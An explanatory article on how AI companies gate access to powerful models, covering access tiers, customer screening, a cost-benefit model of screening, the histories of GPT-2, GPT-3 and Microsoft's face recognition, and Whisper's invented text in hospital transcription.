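# How AI companies decide who may use a powerful model, and for what

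## What is being matched: the model, the user and the task

Access control for artificial intelligence is how a company decides who may use its models, for what kind of work, and with which protections switched on. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies sell them as finished applications, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other businesses build a model into their own products. Some companies also publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy without the company's involvement.

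Companies make many models generally available right away, meaning any customer who signs up or pays can use them without individual approval. For some of the more powerful models, companies instead use access tiers, which are levels of permission that determine which models or functions a customer may use and under which conditions. Customers in a higher tier often face fewer safeguards, which are measures to keep a model from helping to cause harm, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts and banning offenders. Several of these safeguards rely on a classifier, a separate automatic system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the risky ones.

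Setting a tier means judging whether a model, a user and a task fit together. Companies have a reason to focus on the model, because it is the only one of the three they can take their time examining before a launch.

### Capability and safety

A model's capability, meaning what it can do, is a surprisingly poor guide to its safety, which depends on who uses it and for what tasks. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested models both alone and with users.

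*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK were given short medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

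The transcripts show how communication between users and models failed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions around it. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words; the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The most awkward result for access decisions is that the kinds of test a company can run before it has any users were poor predictors of how people fared. Scores on matching questions from medical licensing exams were largely uncorrelated with people's results, and simulated patients were only a weak guide.

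Doctors working with a related model did much better. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a custom GPT-4 system in which the doctor and the model each analyze a case. The system then lays out where they agree and disagree and criticizes each diagnosis. Of the 70 US physicians who took part, 43 began each case with conventional resources alone. They scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% afterward. The other 27 saw the model's opinion first and scored 85%. The workflow mattered as well as the doctors' medical training, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant improvement among doctors who used the unmodified model.

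So the same family of models can be a reasonable aid for a physician in a structured procedure and a poor one for a worried person at home. The evidence for physicians is limited, because the study used written cases rather than patients. In the group that saw the model's opinion second, scores on the decisions a doctor would act on rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

The models in both trials are old, but the problem persists with newer ones. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians using GPT-5 reached 57.5% accuracy on difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without help and 77.1% for the model alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 had the best results of three models on respiratory questions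 but still recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk cases. A product built for health questions can do worse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

Users also differ in how much a given answer can hurt them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale, once without a profile of the user and once with one. The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts, poor health and nobody to turn to. Adding personal details to the question did not fully close the gap. The scores are uncertain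 because the judge was itself a language model and the researchers did not validate it against human experts at scale. They trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) repeats the system safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without its context, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Participants in a US workshop agreed on the milder point that harm depends on context. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

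### Harmful users and unfit tasks

A mismatch can arise because the user means harm, or because a well-meaning user relies on the system for a task it is unfit for. Examples of the second kind are the study participants who used a chatbot to assess symptoms and the hospitals that used OpenAI's transcription model Whisper to write up medical visits. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the other.

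Harmful users are hard to stop because so much of what a model can do is dual use, meaning the same knowledge or ability can serve protective or harmful ends. Security teams and attackers both want to find flaws in software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the example of copywriting, which a company can use for internal messages and a propagandist can use to spread disinformation. A developer cannot tell in advance how the ability will be used.

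Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about misuse can't be answered by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to lure people to a malicious page or attachment. A phishing email may only mention an approaching deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse every phishing request only by refusing to write emails at all.

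They do want models to refuse content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose. The two positions are fairly close, since both accept some intervention in the model. A lot depends on the harm done by false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or legitimate applicants whom a company turns away. Refusing all nude images does fairly little damage to a general-purpose product, whereas refusing all emails would ruin it.

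Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defenses to be placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. Access tiers address the same lack of context where the model is used. A company that has confirmed that an account belongs to a bank's security team knows something relevant that the request doesn't contain.

Identity checks do very little, though, when a well-meaning user brings a task the model is unfit for. Every patient in the Oxford trial would have passed one. Limiting the task helps in such cases, as does having a competent person check the model's output before a decision is made. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) recommends that providers document a model's purpose and shortcomings, and restrict reliance on it in critical settings. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, has separate rules for misuse and for high-risk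 tasks. It prohibits conduct such as breaking into computers without the owner's permission, whoever the user is. It permits high-risk uses, including medical, legal and financial advice, only if a qualified person reviews the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it and the individual concerned learns that AI was involved.

### What a company can vary

Besides granting or refusing access to a model, a company can decide which functions a user gets, which safeguards stay on, what it records, and what a business customer may pass on to its own users.

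Customers may need only a payment card, or they may have to pass know your customer (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking, on who they are and whether their stated purpose is plausible. Approval can be narrow. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, permission through Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for approved security specialists, covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and does not extend to that person's colleagues. The company can still limit what admitted customers can do, for example by capping requests, withholding the ability to run commands on a computer, or supplying a model that is useful for only one job.

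Safeguards can have their own permission levels. Under Microsoft's *Limited access* rules for its Azure cloud service, every customer can adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to change the monitoring for abuse, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program can apply.

Data retention means keeping customers' requests and the model's answers for a set time so that the company can find misuse. Customers with secrets to protect want zero data retention, under which the company keeps none of these records and loses its best chance to spot a pattern of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an analyst who can review hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a filter that must judge a single request immediately. OpenAI does not automatically grant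 zero retention to approved security users, and it applies additional blocks to individual requests from organizations that have it.

Business customers make this matching harder, because the AI company may never deal with the person using the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its general-access models should behave, distinguishes between instructions from Anthropic, from the operators who build products on its models, and from the end users of those products. Anthropic's policy forbids operators from reselling access without authorization or opening it to users in unsupported regions. To help with tracing, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that a business send a scrambled code for each end user, which identifies the person's account without revealing a name.

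OpenAI's *Safety checks* for GPT-5 describes a classifier that sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and OpenAI cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. If each user has an identifying code, OpenAI can block the offender instead of the whole organization. OpenAI concedes that its cybersecurity classifiers will occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work.

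### Three approaches to differential access

A 2025 report on differential access offers a way to choose among these settings. Differential access means shaping who can use an AI system's hacking and security abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The report describes three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them.

Promoting access suits low-risk abilities. The developer releases the system widely, perhaps with its weights, and may offer discounts or technical help to defenders who would otherwise not adopt it. Managing access suits medium-risk abilities. The developer checks customers and gives more access to those it trusts more. A major software supplier might get a model with minimal safeguards, an independent researcher might be able to use it to demonstrate that a flaw is real but not to plan a whole attack, and the general public would keep the ordinary protections.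 Denying access by default suits the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the capabilities of a state. Even then, the developer gives a few selected defenders access or runs the system on their behalf.

The choice between the approaches depends on how capable the model is, who the defenders are, and what the developer hopes to achieve. The report rates capability on the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and uses the model's highest score in any area. It judges defenders by maturity, meaning how securely and competently they can use the system, and by criticality, meaning how much depends on them. The maker of a widely used operating system scores high on both. A water utility may be critical but have no one who could run the tool safely, in which case the report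 recommends that the developer offer support or work through a security contractor.

Each approach has drawbacks. Wide release leaves little oversight. Managed access is slow and expensive to administer, and tends to favor organizations that already have resources. Strict denial can leave defenders without tools that attackers obtain anyway, by theft or from another developer. A more basic weakness, which the report more or less acknowledges, is that it recommends using capability as a stand-in for risk because full risk assessment is so difficult. Assessing the defender partly corrects for this, and the maturity test catches unfit users as well as malicious ones.

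Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from purpose instead. Their first tier is for learning, with modest systems that anyone may use anonymously. The second is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third is for frontier systems, the most capable of their time, and is open only to vetted organizations, with full records and no downloadable weights. A system receives a provisional tier on each of four counts, and the highest applies: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use together with its safety record. A tutoring system with frontier-level capability would therefore be in the third tier, even if its lessons were harmless.

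That rule favors restriction more than differential access does, under which access would depend on whether a given defender could put the system to good use. Toh and Jain also want regulators or a standards body to run the tiers, whereas the 2025 report is written for developers. The two authors acknowledge that their model depends on immature evaluation methods, that it concentrates power in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish weights regardless. Their curves relating access to capability are illustrations and aren't based on measurements.

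### When screening is worth it

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between the approaches depends on. Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a model, and 500 of them are malicious. Screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the 99,500 legitimate ones. Let b be the benefit from each legitimate user who gets in, and h the harm from each malicious user who does.

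| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 99,500 | 500 | 99,500b − 500h |
| Screening | 89,550 | 50 | 89,550b − 50h |
| Total closure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Screening beats open access when

89,550b − 50h > 99,500b − 500h
450h > 9,950b
h/b > 9,950/450 ≈ 22.1

and it beats total closure when

89,550b − 50h > 0
h/b < 89,550/50 = 1,791

Screening turns away about 22 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops, so the harm prevented by stopping one attacker must at least equal the benefit those 22 people lose. It also admits 1,791 legitimate users for every malicious one, so the harm from one attacker must not exceed the benefit to those 1,791 people. If b were $1,000, screening would be the best of the three policies for harms between roughly $22,000 and $1.79 million per attacker.

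By this calculation, promoting access is better below 22, and managing it is better between 22 and 1,791. Above 1,791, a screening process that admits tens of thousands of people would let in too many it should keep out, so the developer should deny access by default. Denial by default is less crude than total closure, since the developer can still admit a handful of organizations it knows well.

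Catching more malicious applicants mainly lets a company share more dangerous models, while rejecting fewer honest ones mainly makes screening worthwhile for milder models. If the company stopped 99% of malicious applicants instead of 90%, the upper limit would rise tenfold, to 17,910, while the lower limit would fall only from 22 to 20. If it instead cut wrongful rejections from 10% to 1%, the lower limit would fall to about 2 and the upper limit would rise only to 1,970.

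The calculation ignores whether the model is fit for the task, so it counts every legitimate user as a gain, even one who follows bad medical advice. It also treats users as interchangeable, although one software supplier's fix may protect millions of people and one attacker may do more damage than the other 499 combined.

A company also does not know the rates. Malicious applicants do not identify themselves, and those who pass the screening and attract no attention afterwards are never counted. If there were 50 malicious applicants instead of 500, the limits would be about 222 and 17,991, and a policy of open access would look right over a far wider range.

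Attackers who fail screening can still get in by taking over approved accounts. If 100 of the 450 rejected attackers did this, the upper limit would drop from 1,791 to 597. Companies therefore have reason to check how approved customers protect their logins and to keep monitoring accounts after approval.

Rival models change what b and h mean. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for counting marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. An attacker who can get half the benefit of a model elsewhere loses only the other half when a company refuses access, so the total harm per attacker would have to exceed 44 times b, rather than 22, for screening to be better than open access. But rejected legitimate users can also go to a rival, so they lose less when a company turns them away, which lowers the threshold again.

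## Early practice: GPT-2, GPT-3 and Microsoft's face recognition

OpenAI first had to decide how widely to share a language model in February 2019, with GPT-2. It had no good estimate of how many people would misuse the model or how much harm they would do, so it released it gradually. With GPT-3, it kept the weights private and reviewed what each customer wanted to build. Microsoft later asked its face recognition customers to register a purpose, and stopped selling some functions altogether.

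### GPT-2: release by size

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject the user chose. But even on topics common in its training data, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuse the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and was not sure it was the right decision. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss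 the consequences.

By May the experiment had become a staged release, in which a developer publishes increasingly large versions of a model and studies the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Between stages, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of GPT-2 and how much human work that took. It also considered how soon others would publish something similar, whether anyone was misusing the earlier versions, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one, but many other groups could already train a similar model, so holding it back would have achieved little.

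OpenAI gave four universities and research institutes early access to the larger GPT-2 models, under individual agreements, so that they could study persuasion, extremist use, bias and detection. In one Cornell study, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

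OpenAI released the full model in November. Cornell's readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to publish. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on selected texts, until it produced propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

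Detecting the model's text was not an easy solution either. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website came from the model, it would catch 95 of those posts but also flag 495 written by people. People would have written roughly five out of six flagged posts. OpenAI thought that a detector in real use might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

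Some AI researchers thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Much of the evidence supports them, though OpenAI's fear was probably too early rather than baseless. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November. More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger language models since August. But people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see the output, so its failure to find misuse is fairly weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more coherent.

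*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release of GPT-2 caused debate but that others still recommend the tactic. It also describes how the tactic can fail. In 2022 Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

Another weakness is that the developer chooses who examines the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board make that choice, partly because outside auditors may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results.

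### Structured access

A staged release controls when people get a model, but not what they do with it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind a different approach, in which the developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares this approach to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

Shevlane classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure, meaning that OpenAI shared some information and kept the rest back. He considers model size a very imprecise control, because a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. The trouble with selective disclosure, in his view, is that any amount of information that is enough for the good uses of a technology is also enough for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Researchers at Microsoft published the model but left out the last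 piece of code needed to produce text. Users could produce no text without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they had the whole system. A developer also can't take back information it has shared, or stop recipients from passing it on.

Structured access needs controls on use, which determine who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Both are much easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medicine from the training data, but it could also refuse customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. It can also limit how many requests customers make, watch for those who break the rules, and change the rules later.

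One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds that open release lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. That is a reasonable case for outside rules, but it doesn't help much where there are none. OpenAI wrote and enforced its own rules for its next model.

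### GPT-3: review of each application

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: it needed the revenue, few organizations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse more easily if it could cut off access. The API began as a private beta, and customers had to request an invitation. A separate program for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants but admitted very few at first.

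Customers admitted from the waiting list could experiment with the model but needed further permission to launch a product. Tingiris (2021), in the unofficial guide *Exploring GPT-3*, advised developers to read OpenAI's rules before investing much time, since OpenAI judged every application individually. Its chapter *Going live* (Packt) explains that an application counted as live once more than five people received the model's output, even if they were all colleagues. Anyone who launched without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

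Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the intended use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse. Applicants used OpenAI's review form to describe their safety measures and give the maximum length of inputs and answers. They also had to supply a video of the application running, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI said it typically replied within two business days.

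OpenAI's decisions depended heavily on how open-ended an application was. An application that produced large amounts of text on any subject was easy to misuse, and it was safer if it kept to a narrow topic, limited the length of its answers or had a person check them. As Shevlane describes the rules, OpenAI considered it generally safe to extract keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and decided on social media posts case by case. It did not want open-ended chatbots, but would probably have accepted one that answered only questions about mathematics. A developer could build the mathematics chatbot by putting a few worked examples before each question, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about politics. The model would tend to follow the pattern, and OpenAI could check whether the developer kept the examples in place.

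Other limits were more specific:

- **Social media:** In February 2021 OpenAI made clear that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*.
- **Summaries:** OpenAI sometimes approved summarizing tools if they took no more than 150 tokens (short pieces of text), or about a paragraph, and used its content filter. A developer who asked about this rule in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* came away thinking that OpenAI might accept a 600-token text cut into four parts.
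- **Disclosure:** Developers could not lead people to believe that a human had written the model's replies, as an answer in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* explains.

The best-known refusal involved Samantha, a customizable chatbot that game designer Jason Rohrer built on GPT-3. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* recounts that one user had it imitate a dead fiancée. According to NDTV (2021), OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or close it, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused to add one, and OpenAI cut off his access. The case shows that a review of applications can miss how people will use a product, because OpenAI was judging the design without knowing who the users would be.

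The rules also hindered legitimate developers. In another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one complained that OpenAI had changed the rules halfway through a project and no longer allowed the application. The developer saw little danger in a character who talks freely inside a game. Another participant had tested a general-knowledge chatbot without the content filter, and it repeatedly said that a racist word was not racist.

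OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 API on November 18, 2021, so any developer in a supported country could sign up. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to its progress with safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, and monitoring for misuse. It still reviewed developers' apps before launch. It also banned some content outright, such as adult material, because its systems could not reliably tell acceptable cases from harmful ones.

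OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) adds that the company had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. By then it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. It had worried most about political disinformation, but it also found advertisements for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of answers to prevent long misleading articles, a danger it had partly misjudged. The limits had shaped many developers' products, but they had little effect on rule-breaking in a pilot study.

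OpenAI ended the review about a year after it ended the waiting list. From October 25, 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, and from November 9 they no longer had to register one. OpenAI relied instead on automated and manual monitoring.

### Microsoft: registration of a purpose

Custom Neural Voice, an AI service that Microsoft sells through Azure, creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. AT&T used it for a talking Bugs Bunny in a store, but it could also help a fraudster impersonate someone. Microsoft (2022) describes how the company restricted who could buy the service, defined the acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part in making the voice.

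On June 21, 2022, Microsoft extended this approach to face recognition under its Limited Access policy. New customers had to apply, and approval depended on who they were and what they intended to do. Existing customers would lose access unless they were approved by June 30, 2023. Fortune (2022) gives the example of Uber, which used the technology to check that the driver matched the account on file. InnovationAus' *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* mentions finding duplicate or blocked users and personalizing shared devices as other uses that could qualify.

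Microsoft left face detection, which finds faces in a picture without identifying them, generally available. In its main face service, it applied the new requirement only to verification, which checks whether a face belongs to the expected person, and identification, which looks for a match among many people (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, 2022).

Microsoft withdrew other functions from general sale, including those that were supposed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph, and customers could not apply for access to them. Microsoft closed these functions to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them.

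The reasoning came from the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI, which it published the same day. One of its goals is that a system must be "fit for purpose", meaning that it validly solves the problem it was designed for (Microsoft, 2022). A team has to define the problem, explain how well the model's inputs and outputs represent what they are meant to, and decide before release which errors it will tolerate. It must then give customers evidence for each intended use. If the team finds evidence that the system does not work for a use, it must either stop promoting that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

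Reading emotions from faces did badly on this test. Checking customers could not have fixed this, because experts do not agree on what an emotion is, and the link between facial expression and feeling varies across regions, groups of people and situations.

Besides validity, Microsoft worried about privacy and about customers who might use estimates of age or gender to discriminate or deny people services. It made an exception for tools such as Seeing AI, its own application for people with disabilities. The exception is less inconsistent than it looks, because Microsoft controls what that application does with the estimates.

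Even an approved use can go wrong. Microsoft found that some errors it had first attributed to unequal performance across groups were caused by dark or blurred pictures, and it gave customers tools to check image quality and measure accuracy on their own data. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires approved customers to keep meaningful human oversight.

The policy is still in force. According to Microsoft, it covers face identification and verification, celebrity recognition, and synthetic voices and avatars, among other services. Only customers whom Microsoft manages directly are eligible. They must choose a use when they register, and they should hear back within 5 to 10 business days, though some reviews take longer. Microsoft may ask them to verify their details again. Police departments in the United States may not use the face recognition services, under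 a ban that Microsoft dates to June 2020.

### Why review by hand did not scale

The three schemes differ mainly in what the company judged before it granted access.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Microsoft's face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company judged | The model, by size | Each application | The customer's purpose, and whether the function worked |
| Main evidence | Tests and partners' research | Written answers and a video | Registration for a defined use |
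| Could the company revoke access? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the initial decision could miss | Who used the model, and for what | How people used the application after launch | Customers who departed from their stated purpose |

A company can judge a model once per version, however many people use it, but it has to judge applications one by one, and often again when a product changes. By March 2021 developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat. If each review took an hour, one person could have reviewed them all in about two months. But tens of thousands of developers already had access, and OpenAI then opened the service to many more. If 50,000 developers had each submitted two applications a year, the reviews at that rate would have taken 100,000 hours a year, or about 56 people working full time.

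The number of applications is only part of the explanation, since a company could hire 56 people. GPT-3 could attempt almost any task involving text, so reviewers kept meeting uses that the rules did not cover. OpenAI's change log lists nine revisions between February 2021 and November 2022. Reviewers also saw a plan and a short demonstration, but much of the misuse became visible only once people were using the model.

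Monitoring examines how a model is actually used and costs far less per application, but it may catch an offender only after some harm has occurred. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* says that better automated monitoring allowed OpenAI to end the review. It gives no error rates for either method, so it is hard to tell how much protection was lost. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make launches easier.

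Microsoft could keep reviewing customers because it offered only a few specialized functions, to customers it already dealt with, for uses it had defined in advance. A general-purpose model has no short list of functions to approve or withdraw. For example, OpenAI's current policy prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But OpenAI cannot simply remove that ability from its models the way Microsoft withdrew a function.

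OpenAI still approves a few kinds of customer individually, including police, intelligence agencies, and platforms that resell direct access to its models. For larger groups, it has since adopted automated identity checks, as in Trusted Access for Cyber.

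## Whisper in hospitals: a good transcription model used for the wrong task

In September 2022, shortly before it ended its review of GPT-3 applications, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns recorded speech into text. Anyone can download the weights, and OpenAI also sells access to the model through its API. Software companies soon built it into tools that write up medical visits. Neither they nor the hospitals that adopted the tools meant any harm.

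OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts of uneven quality. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), the variety of this material helped the model cope with background noise, accents and different styles of speaking. On many standard tests it did about as well as systems tuned for those tests. One part of Whisper processes the sound, and another writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece based partly on the ones before it. The second part works much like a language model, so it can keep producing plausible text when the recording contains nothing to transcribe.

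Developers usually measure transcription by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

Here S is the number of words the system got wrong, I the number it added, D the number it left out, and N the number actually spoken. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on interviews with 537 people. For speakers without a language disorder, the services averaged about 7 errors per 100 words. After the researchers adjusted for differences between speakers and recordings, Whisper had a lower error rate than the Amazon, AssemblyAI and Microsoft services, but a higher one than Google's and Rev AI's.

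OpenAI's *Model Card* for Whisper recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccuracy could lead to bad outcomes. It also strongly recommends that users first test the model in their own setting. Doctors base decisions on medical notes, though a note is not itself a decision.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that are not in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens, using nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people from a research archive. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging 10 seconds, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Because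 invented text tended to change from one run to the next, they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of those included text the researchers classed as harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained false signs of authority, such as website links. When one person talked about a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and killing a number of people. When another described a viral illness, Whisper added that the speaker had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics", which do not exist. The researchers judged only the text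 and did not track what happened to anyone as a result.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. The gap was slightly wider when the researchers matched the two groups by age, education and other characteristics. Pauses are a likely reason, since about 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained little or no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that very old people and non-native speakers face the same problem, which is a concern for a tool used in hospitals.

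The 1.4% figure could be too low or too high. The method missed any invention that was identical in both runs, but OpenAI appears to have improved Whisper in late November 2023, and in December only 12 of the 187 segments still produced inventions. A fresh check of 250 random segments found one new case.

The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable invented text. They had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Whisper. But Mei and colleagues, using transcripts from October 2023, also found invented text only in Whisper's output, at a rate of at least 0.9%. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 involved speakers with aphasia.

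### Adoption by hospitals

*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation published that October, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using a Whisper-based tool from a company called Nabla. Nabla had trained the model further on medical language and had used it to transcribe and summarize an estimated 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

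Nabla replied that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. It said no model was perfect and that clinicians currently had to edit and approve each note, though this could change. But its tool deleted the original recording, for what the company called "data safety reasons". A doctor who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory, and nobody could later count how much invented text doctors had missed. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, made this objection to the reporters. Deletion can benefit patients, who may not want companies to keep such recordings. A California legislator told the reporters that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology vendors.

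OpenAI told the reporters that it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used such findings in its updates.

Some developers described much higher error rates than the academic study had found. One researcher reported invented text in 8 of every 10 transcripts of public meetings, and an engineer reported it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are personal accounts, and a long recording offers many more chances for an error than a 10-second one. The investigation did not identify any patient who was harmed, but such a case would be hard to find because medical visits are confidential.

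### Why average accuracy was a poor guide

Word error rate gives every word equal weight. Writing "do" instead of "don't" counts as one error, however much it changes a doctor's instructions. Invented words also have little effect on the score. The speakers in *Careless Whisper* said about 14 words per segment, so adding 14 invented words to 1.4% of the segments would raise Whisper's word error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Whisper outranked three services in the later comparison, where the best and worst were 3 points apart for speakers without aphasia. With a gap that small, a service that makes up sentences can easily outrank one that never does.

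The rate per segment also looks small until someone multiplies it by the length of a consultation. Suppose a hospital uses Whisper for 10,000 consultations of 10 minutes each. Each consultation has 60 segments of 10 seconds, which makes 600,000 in total. At the rate from spring 2023:

600,000 × 0.014 = 8,400 segments with invented text
8,400 × 0.38 ≈ 3,200 segments with harmful inventions
1 − (1 − 0.014)^60 ≈ 57% of consultations with at least one invention

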